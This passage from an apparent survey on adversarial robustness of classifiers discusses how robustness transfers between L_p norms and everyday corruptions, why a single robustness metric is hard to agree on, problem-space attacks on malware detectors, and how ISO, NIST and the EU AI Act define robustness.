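To look for it in real images, they trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against either one kind of perturbation or several. When training against several, they used the most harmful attack on each image. The MNIST radii were 0.3 in L-infinity, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2.

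| Training on MNIST | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training against L1 or L2 attacks protects fairly well against the other, but it doesn't help against L-infinity attacks, and L-infinity training doesn't help against L1 or L2 attacks. If there were no trade-off, a single network could be as robust in each norm as a network trained only for that norm, and its accuracy against the worst of the three would be about 72%. The best single network in the experiments reached 52.4%.

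The results on CIFAR-10 were milder. The radii were 4/255 in L-infinity and 2,000/255 (about 7.8) in L1. The last column is for rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L1 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested |
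| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | not tested | 82.5% |
| L-infinity and L1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | not tested |
| L-infinity and rotation | 93.1% | 69.6% | not tested | 75.2% |

A classifier trained against L1 perturbations alone kept 53.4% accuracy under L-infinity perturbations, though L1 robustness guarantees L-infinity robustness only up to a radius of 0.65/255 (the L1 budget of 2,000/255 spread over 3,072 values), about a sixth of the radius tested. On MNIST, the guaranteed radius is 0.013, less than a twentieth of the test radius of 0.3, and L1 training gave no L-infinity protection. Protection may fade as the tested radius extends further beyond the guaranteed one, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

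On CIFAR-10, the network trained against both L-infinity and L1 attacks was right 61.1% of the time under the worse of the two, about five points below the 66.2% ceiling if there were no trade-off. The larger problem is that a network trained against only one kind of perturbation may have little protection against another.

A network that withstands two kinds of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L-infinity change that together used one full budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L1 and L-infinity changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that such mixtures give an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

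### Robustness that was only hidden gradients

When Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that need only the classifier's answers, the MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes lost most of its accuracy in L1 and L2. Attacks that follow gradients, such as projected gradient descent, had left its accuracy high in both norms. Researchers call this gradient masking, where changes that cause errors exist but following the gradient doesn't find them.

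The cause lies in the network's first layer, which learned filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds a threshold of roughly 0.3, the training radius. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and an L-infinity attacker can't push them past the threshold. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn a black pixel fully white. But the filters' slope at 0 is zero, so a gradient-based attack gets no signal that brightening the pixel would help and doesn't change it.

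Networks trained against all three norms learned the same filters, and their apparent L1 and L2 robustness was partly spurious too. Repeating the training attacks at test time would have missed this. Testing whether robustness has carried over to a new norm therefore requires at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, especially on MNIST.

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) introduces a new attack and reports that the best adversarially trained networks of the time failed to withstand L2 and L-infinity perturbations simultaneously.

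### Which norm to train against

Risse and colleagues found that L-infinity training carries over surprisingly well to L2. They compared small MNIST networks trained by several methods. With plain adversarial training, the L-infinity network had a better robustness curve than the L2 network in both norms. The same was true when they combined adversarial training with a margin penalty, and that L-infinity network also beat MMR-Universal in both norms. With a third method, which trains on a provable bound, the L2 network was ahead in L2 only up to a radius of about 1.2.

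Gradient masking could have inflated these L2 results. The later version of the paper describes measuring L2 robustness with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which follows gradients. Risse and colleagues compared attack-based curves with exact distances on one simple robust network and found them very similar, particularly at small radii. This makes masking less likely but doesn't rule it out for the other networks.

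Kang, Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on larger photographs in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against 32 attacks of five types: L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic distortion, and changes to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store an image. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, but it gave higher accuracy than L-infinity training against all the other types.

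The radii may explain part of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues compared an L-infinity radius of 8 with an L2 radius of 2,400, both in steps of 1/255. Changing all 150,528 values of one of their images by 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 3,100, so the L2 radius is 77% of the longest change the L-infinity radius allows. For MNIST, Croce and Hein list the usual radii as 0.1 in L-infinity and 0.3 in L2. Changing all 784 values by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 2.8, over nine times the L2 radius. If Risse and colleagues trained with these radii, L-infinity training exposed their networks to far longer changes than L2 training did, which makes its better L2 curve less surprising.

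It can't be the whole explanation. Against the stronger half of the attacks, L2 training at a single large radius did at least as well as L-infinity training, even though Kang and colleagues chose the best L-infinity radius for each attack.

The choice of test radii can also change whether robustness appears to carry over to other norms. In Croce and Hein's experiments, an MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes kept 95.3% accuracy under attacks in all three norms, while Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained network kept 6.8%. The networks differ, but Tramèr and Boneh also used radii that were 10 times as large in L1, almost 7 times in L2 and 3 times in L-infinity. L-infinity training protects against L2 attacks at the smaller radii but not at the larger ones.

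Kang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a range of radii for every type of change. The smallest should be mild enough that a network trained on it keeps nearly all its ordinary accuracy, and the largest should either greatly reduce the accuracy of trained networks or confuse people. To show why, they deliberately picked mismatched ranges from their own results, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were.

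Later work on L_p norms is more encouraging about L-infinity training. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter ImageNet network only against L-infinity changes, and it was more robust than earlier L-infinity-trained networks to L2 changes as well. That comparison doesn't show how an L2-trained network of the same size would have done.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) helps explain why protection might carry over. An L1 attack usually makes large changes to a few values, which an L-infinity limit forbids. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single value and ran three L1 attacks within that cap. In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained network, the attack kept at least 95% of its success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less. One attack on a CIFAR-10 network, with an L1 budget of 4, succeeded on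 96.9% of images without a cap and on 93.0% with a cap of 8/255.

Most of the images on which this L1 attack could succeed therefore also had an adversarial example inside the usual L-infinity ball. Croce and Hein had found that, on ordinarily trained networks, none of the changes produced by their L1 attack fell inside their L-infinity ball. The two results are compatible, because an attack that concentrates its changes may not need to concentrate them to succeed. Trimming a finished L1 change to fit the L-infinity limit lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with searching within that limit from the start.

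For adversarially trained networks, the effect of the cap varied much more. Shirian and colleagues didn't test whether training in one norm protects against another, so their work neither confirms nor overturns the 2019 comparisons.

### Attacks that no norm describes

Elastic distortion moves pixels instead of adding to their values. Kang and colleagues found that training against it protects poorly against the other four types. Training against strong distortions raised accuracy on them but lowered it on everything else. Training at a single radius would not have revealed this drop, because it appeared only as the training distortions grew.

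The same trade-off hurts norm-trained networks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, the L-infinity-trained network misclassified almost every spatially distorted image. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, an ImageNet benchmark of attacks not used in training, including four new ones. They conclude that existing defences gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks and that L-infinity tests give a narrow picture of robustness.

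These are worst-case tests, and a network that fails them may still cope with most of the distortions that occur by chance.

### From norm training to fog and blur

Researchers disagreed for years about whether adversarial training helps against everyday corruptions. Kireev and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the training radius. Earlier researchers had mostly used published robust networks, whose radii were chosen to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks at many radii and tested them on 15 everyday corruptions.

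| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| L-infinity, radius 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | not reported | 73.8% |
| L2, best radius tried | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Training with a radius of 1/255 removed almost a third of the errors on corrupted images, while a radius of 8/255 slightly lowered accuracy on them. A larger radius adds resistance to corruption but also causes more errors on unaltered images. Those errors tend to carry over to the corrupted versions, so beyond some point the loss outweighs the gain.

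A leaderboard of L-infinity robustness is a poor guide to accuracy in bad weather. At the leaderboard's radius of 8/255, an ordinary network scores about 0% and a network trained at that radius scores far higher, yet the two are almost equally accurate on corrupted images. A third network, trained at an eighth of that radius, is more accurate on corrupted images than either.

L2 training improved average accuracy on all four groups of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), even though the corrupted images lie many times further from the originals than the slightly perturbed images used in training. Within those groups, however, accuracy on fog and loss of contrast fell with every method.

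But adding random Gaussian noise to half of the training images worked better than either kind of adversarial training, so the gain doesn't require adversarial search. Some of this advantage arises because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. Adding noise to only half of the images matters because a network that sees noise on every image adapts to the strength of that noise. When Kireev and colleagues varied the noise at test time, such a network's loss was lowest near the strength it had trained on and rose with weaker as well as stronger noise. The adversarially trained network didn't have this problem.

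The improvement nearly vanished on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under corruption was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with L-infinity training and 48.4% with L2 training, using the best radius found for each norm. The gain of eight or nine points on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect that dataset more than the norms. Kireev and colleagues also chose each radius by testing many, and someone who doesn't know which corruptions to expect would have to guess it.

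### Changes that nobody made on purpose

Software produces all 15 of these corruptions. Photographs can also differ from the training data because they come from another camera, another place or an unusual angle. Researchers call these differences natural distribution shifts. Such a photograph has no original version to subtract from it, so a norm can't measure the size of the change.

Taori and colleagues studied natural shifts in 2020 and, as Kireev and colleagues report, observed that improvements on synthetic changes don't necessarily carry over to real ones. To expect a high L_p score to help with real photographs, we would need it to improve accuracy under synthetic corruption, and that improvement to carry over to natural shifts. The ImageNet-100 results weakly support the first step, and the observation by Taori and colleagues casts doubt on the second.

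Robustness to a synthetic change sometimes carries over to a natural one. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which better accuracy on synthetic blur came with better accuracy on photographs that were blurred when taken. Synthetic blur closely imitates natural blur, but a small L-infinity perturbation does not closely imitate the effect of photographing a familiar object from an unfamiliar angle.

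## Why a single standard robustness metric is hard to agree on

Robustness to one kind of input change carries over only partly to others. A standard metric would therefore have to specify which changes to test, how large they may be and how to combine the results. Researchers who make these choices differently can rank the same classifiers differently, even if they agree on every measurement.

### One set of distances, several rankings

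As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that two classifiers have these minimum L-infinity distances on the same five images, in steps of 1/255:

| Classifier | Minimum distances | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 80% | 20% | 5.6 |
| B | 0, 2, 3, 10, 11 | 40% | 40% | 5.2 |

A has higher robust accuracy at the small radius and a larger average distance, while B has higher robust accuracy at the large radius. A single image can also change the average substantially. If B's last distance were 16 instead of 11, its average would rise to 6.2 and exceed A's, with no change in its robust accuracy at either radius.

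Rankings of real classifiers also shift with the radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet at a range of radii. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of these moves reflect tiny differences in accuracy, though. At the usual ImageNet radius, the top three networks scored between 53.0% and 53.9% on 1,000 images, so nine images separated first place from third.

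Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, a score that doesn't require choosing a radius. For each image, they take the largest minimum distance that any network in their collection achieves. A network's score is its average minimum distance divided by the average of these best distances. In the illustration, the best distances are 0, 6, 6, 10 and 11, which add up to 33. A scores 28/33, or 85%, and B scores 26/33, or 79%.

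Both classifiers have the same divisor, so the index ranks them as the average distance does and is just as sensitive to single images. The index avoids the choice of a radius by giving every radius equal weight, so robustness also counts at radii where the true label may have changed. A CIFAR-10 network scores higher if its prediction stays the same at 40/255, although changes of 32/255 can already turn an image into another class.

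### Averages and worst cases

A single score for several kinds of perturbation also needs a rule for combining the results. This is easier to see with the index, which expresses each result as a share of the best in that norm. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested, and its last two columns combine each network's four scores in two simple ways.

| Perturbations used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Average | Lowest |
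|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 | 50.9 | 25.5 |
| L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 | 65.6 | 43.3 |
| L2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 62.7 | 50.1 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 57.7 | 45.6 |

Of the 20 networks, the one trained against L-infinity has the highest L-infinity score, the one trained against L1 has the highest average score, and the one trained against L2 has the highest minimum score.

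An average makes sense if the changes arise by chance and testers know roughly how often each kind occurs. Without that knowledge, the weights are arbitrary. If L-infinity counted three times as much as each of the other norms, the L-infinity-trained network would have the highest average.

If an attacker can choose the perturbation, a classifier's worst score across the norms is a better guide than its average, because strength in one norm can't make up for weakness in another. But the harshest test then decides the result, so if testers set one radius so high that every classifier scores close to zero, the other scores no longer matter.

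Worst-case robustness to several attacks can also be measured in more than one way. Tramèr and Boneh counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack, which is stricter than taking the lowest of the separate scores. A network with 70% robust accuracy in each of two tests may pass both on 40% to 70% of the images, depending on how many of the same images it fails on.

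### Scores that depend on the attack

Even with a fixed norm and radius, a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than originally reported. They also describe a warning sign, "hardness inversion", in which a classifier does better against a more powerful attacker. An attacker who knows everything about a network can do anything that an attacker who sees only its outputs can do, so if the better-informed attacker succeeds less often, the test has missed errors.

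AutoAttack reduces this problem by combining four attacks, but it does not show how many errors it still misses. Scionis and colleagues estimated this with larger ensembles, drawn from seven algorithms that search for the smallest harmful perturbation. For each image, an ensemble keeps the smallest distance any of its attacks finds. Suppose one attack finds distances of 3 and 9 on two images, and another finds 7 and 4. Their averages are 6 and 5.5, but the ensemble keeps 3 and 4, which average 3.5.

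Running every attack at full length would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues limited the number of queries, or passes through the network. They started from zero and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. They chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on the other 13. The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13, at the standard radii and with 12,000 queries.

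| Norm | Networks on which the ensemble at least matched AutoAttack | Average fall in robust accuracy | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points | 4.8 points |
| L-infinity | 5 of 13 | none (0.2-point rise) | 0.2 points |

The L-infinity result supports existing leaderboards, since AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the new ensemble in the norm researchers use most. The L2 errors are larger and occur mostly on ImageNet. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points on the five ImageNet networks and 0.7 points on the eight CIFAR-10 networks. The largest drop was from 20.3% to 15.5%.

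All five ImageNet networks were trained against L-infinity perturbations. Testing whether their robustness carries over to L2 takes particular care, because a weak attack would exaggerate the carryover. But the new ensemble had little effect on rankings. Among the five ImageNet networks with the highest L2 scores, only two swapped places, and they were 0.1 points apart under the new ensemble.

These drops are minimum estimates of AutoAttack's error, because the ensembles can miss adversarial examples too. All the attacks in the ensembles follow gradients, so the ensembles can overestimate the robustness of networks whose gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples, as is the case for some MNIST networks.

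Scionis and colleagues also suggest saving time by rejecting a new network if its robustness curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000. Further queries can only lower the new network's curve. This comparison shows which network does better under the 12,000-query test, but it doesn't prove which is more robust, because a stronger attack might lower the established network's curve even further.

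### Starting from the attacker

Testing a classifier with a perfect attack in a perfectly chosen norm could still measure its robustness to the wrong threat. Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to improve security should start with a real system and ask what an attacker could do to it. They define an adversarial example as any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a slightly altered copy of another input.

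They divide attackers by what they can submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past both cameras and guards |
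| Any input with the required content or function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most research on defences at the time gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and a small L_p budget. This setting resembles the first row of the table, the only row for which Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example. Someone watching a pirated boxing match doesn't mind an obvious border around the picture, so the uploader isn't limited to small changes. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance.

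Gilmer and colleagues go further than Sharif, Bauer and Reiter. They say that even if an L_p norm matched human perception perfectly, the usual test would lack a strong security motivation, because real attackers rarely need to make undetectable changes.

They also examine the examples other researchers used to justify studying small perturbations. The most common was a stop sign with subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Wind can also blow a sign down, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

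A robust classifier may be easier to attack than an undefended one by the simplest method, which is to submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. If a defence raises the error rate on unaltered images from 5% to 15%, the average number of attempts falls from 20 to about 7. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed increased this error rate, which made the defended networks more vulnerable to the attack than an undefended network.

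Researchers tested the best MNIST network of the time, which had been trained against L-infinity perturbations of 0.3, on changes that preserve content. One attack could change the background in any way but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another drew straight lines across the digits at random angles. It required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

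The images with altered backgrounds are so far from the originals that an L_p ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits. A better score inside the usual ball would therefore be little evidence of robustness to this attack. MNIST is easy to attack this way because its digits have plain backgrounds, but the experiment shows how a network can do well under one set of limits on the attacker and fail completely under another.

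Gilmer and colleagues recommend studying attacks that already happen and considering defences outside the classifier. A voice assistant, for example, could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which would help even if an attacker could still fool its speech recognition.

### The price of realistic rules

Realistic rules are hard to turn into a score. No known formula determines whether an altered photograph still clearly shows the same person. Two teams could interpret "the same person" differently, which would make their scores impossible to compare.

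Robustness certificates are even harder to obtain because they require an exact description of the permitted changes, and nobody has such a description for every way to disguise a face.

Gilmer and colleagues credit the L_p rules with making follow-up research easier, and they admit that learned distances rely on the same kind of network that is being tested. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the L_p problem as a toy version of a harder one and hoped that its solution would generalise. But according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions by 2018 mostly optimised the L_p score directly and seemed not to generalise.

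One proposed compromise is to choose several families of content-preserving changes and keep some out of training. The classifier's error on the held-out families then gives a score that anyone can reproduce. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) proposes a score that is even easier to compute, the error rate on images with random noise. Neither test requires a search for the worst perturbation, so a weak attack can't make the classifier look more robust than it is. But neither score sets a minimum for accuracy against someone who does search.

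Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagrees with part of its argument. In a section under his own name, he says that how often a classifier errs on a standard test set matters less for security than whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image from each original, a negligible share of all possible images, yet most undefended networks misclassify it. An attacker can exploit such predictable errors even if they are rare among all inputs.

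He would weigh ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy by estimating how often attacks will occur. If a fraction q of inputs come from an attacker, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. A second defence was never the best choice, even though it was more accurate than logit pairing on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended network.

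Which network is best can depend on how often inputs are attacked. Suppose an undefended network has 95% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while two defended networks have 90% and 30%, and 88% and 60%. The undefended network has the highest expected accuracy until attacks reach about 10% of inputs, and the most robust network does after that. At that point, both have an expected accuracy of about 85%, while the middle network has about 84%. If a weak attack overstated the robust accuracies, defending the network would look worthwhile at too low an attack rate.

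Researchers also keep using L_p norms so that they can compare new results with old ones. In *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, Sperl and Böttinger (2020) complain that the field lacks meaningful and generally applicable robustness metrics. But they measure their own defence with L_p norms, partly so that others can compare it with earlier work.

Proposed replacements often apply to only some attacks or networks. For example, *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Dong and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Noise Sensitivity Score. For each image, the score divides the gap between the predicted class and the nearest competing class by the speed at which noise closes that gap. A gap of 6 that shrinks by 2 per unit of noise gives a score of 3. The score assumes that the noise keeps growing in one direction, so it suits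 the fast gradient sign method but not projected gradient descent, which can change direction at every step.

Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger argument about security claims, because a robustness score measured on changes that no attacker would bother to make is weak evidence of protection. But their approach needs a different test for each application, so it can't provide the single standard that a leaderboard requires.

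### Data without pixels

Many classifiers don't process images. A malware detector, for example, typically converts a program into a list of features, such as a 1 for each permission the program requests and each system function it calls. An L_p norm can measure changes to this list, but the attacker has to change the program itself, so a limit on the norm can exclude working attacks and still allow changes that wouldn't work.

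In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues place the program in the "problem space" and the list in the "feature space". Converting a changed list back into an image is simple, because changing a number changes a pixel. With software, the attacker may know which change to the list would fool the detector but have no direct way to build a working program with that list. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The conversion between program and list usually has no usable gradient either, so the attacker can't use one to work out from the detector's answer how to change the code.

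Suppose adding one feature would make a malicious app look harmless. To add it, the attacker copies working code from a harmless app, which also brings in 40 other features that Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The L0 distance is now 41 instead of 1, but the malware still works and the attacker doesn't care about the distance. Removing a single permission has an L0 distance of only 1 but may break the malware. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a usable attack.

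Pierazzi and colleagues replace the norm with four constraints:

- *Available transformations* are the edits that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- *Preserved semantics* means that the program still does its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker checks this with a set of tests.
- *Plausibility* means that the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
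- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attack survives ordinary cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors fails the last of these. It only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions, and kept the total change below a fixed limit. The malware kept working, but a simple program could find and delete permissions that the app never used.

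Pierazzi and colleagues instead transplanted code from other apps. They evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of it, using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps. Each altered app took a few minutes to produce on average. They conclude that a limit on changes to the feature list is less relevant for attacks on real programs.

The four constraints describe realistic attacks better than a norm does, but they don't produce a common scale. Two teams that use different tests or permit different edits will measure robustness to different attacks. Checking plausibility may require an expert to inspect each app, which would be slow for thousands of them.

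*Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) makes the problem more manageable for Windows malware by allowing only edits that preserve the program's function by design. The attacker searches over the settings of those edits and tries to make as few edits as possible. The number of edits could measure the size of an attack, but it wouldn't be comparable with a radius for images or with a count of edits to Android apps, which are of a different kind.

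Other kinds of data have their own difficulties. In text, adding the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. In a table, the norm depends on the units: a change of €1,000 in income far outweighs a change of one year in age, but the two count equally if the table lists income in thousands. Delaying a sound recording by a fraction of a second can change almost every stored value without changing what people hear.

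L_p norms sometimes make sense outside images. Gilmer and colleagues mention earlier work on spam filters that gave a realistic reason for using an L0 limit. Such a limit comes from the attacker's situation, so it can't simply be carried over to another task.

### What official standards specify

Official definitions of robustness are broad and leave the choice of metric open. Wang and colleagues compare several from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. A 2022 draft, ISO/IEC DIS 25059, defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". An earlier standard used "ability" instead of "degree", so the new wording implies that robustness is something to measure. But no test can cover every circumstance, and the definition doesn't specify which ones matter most.

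ISO/IEC TR 24028, from 2020, gives a definition closer to a norm ball. It describes a robust classifier as one that handles both known inputs and other inputs within a certain range of them. To turn this into a test, someone has to choose how to measure the range and how large it should be.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with neural networks, and part 1, published in 2021, describes methods for assessing their robustness. The 2022 draft of part 2 ties robustness to a domain, the set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. This fits the view that a test should depend on the application, since a road camera and a hospital scanner receive different inputs. None of the definitions that Wang and colleagues report names a norm or a radius.

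The standards also disagree about how robustness relates to reliability. The 2022 draft treats robustness as part of reliability, while TR 24028 treats reliability as part of robustness. A German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns differences between the data used in development and in deployment. It places rotations and shifts under corruption, although Engstrom and colleagues showed that an attacker can search for the most harmful rotation. The same change can therefore call for an average-case or a worst-case test, depending on whether an attacker causes it.

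The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, provides shared terms for attacks and defences but doesn't set a pass mark. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is legally binding, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers should address where appropriate. It also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but doesn't specify a norm, a radius or a minimum score.
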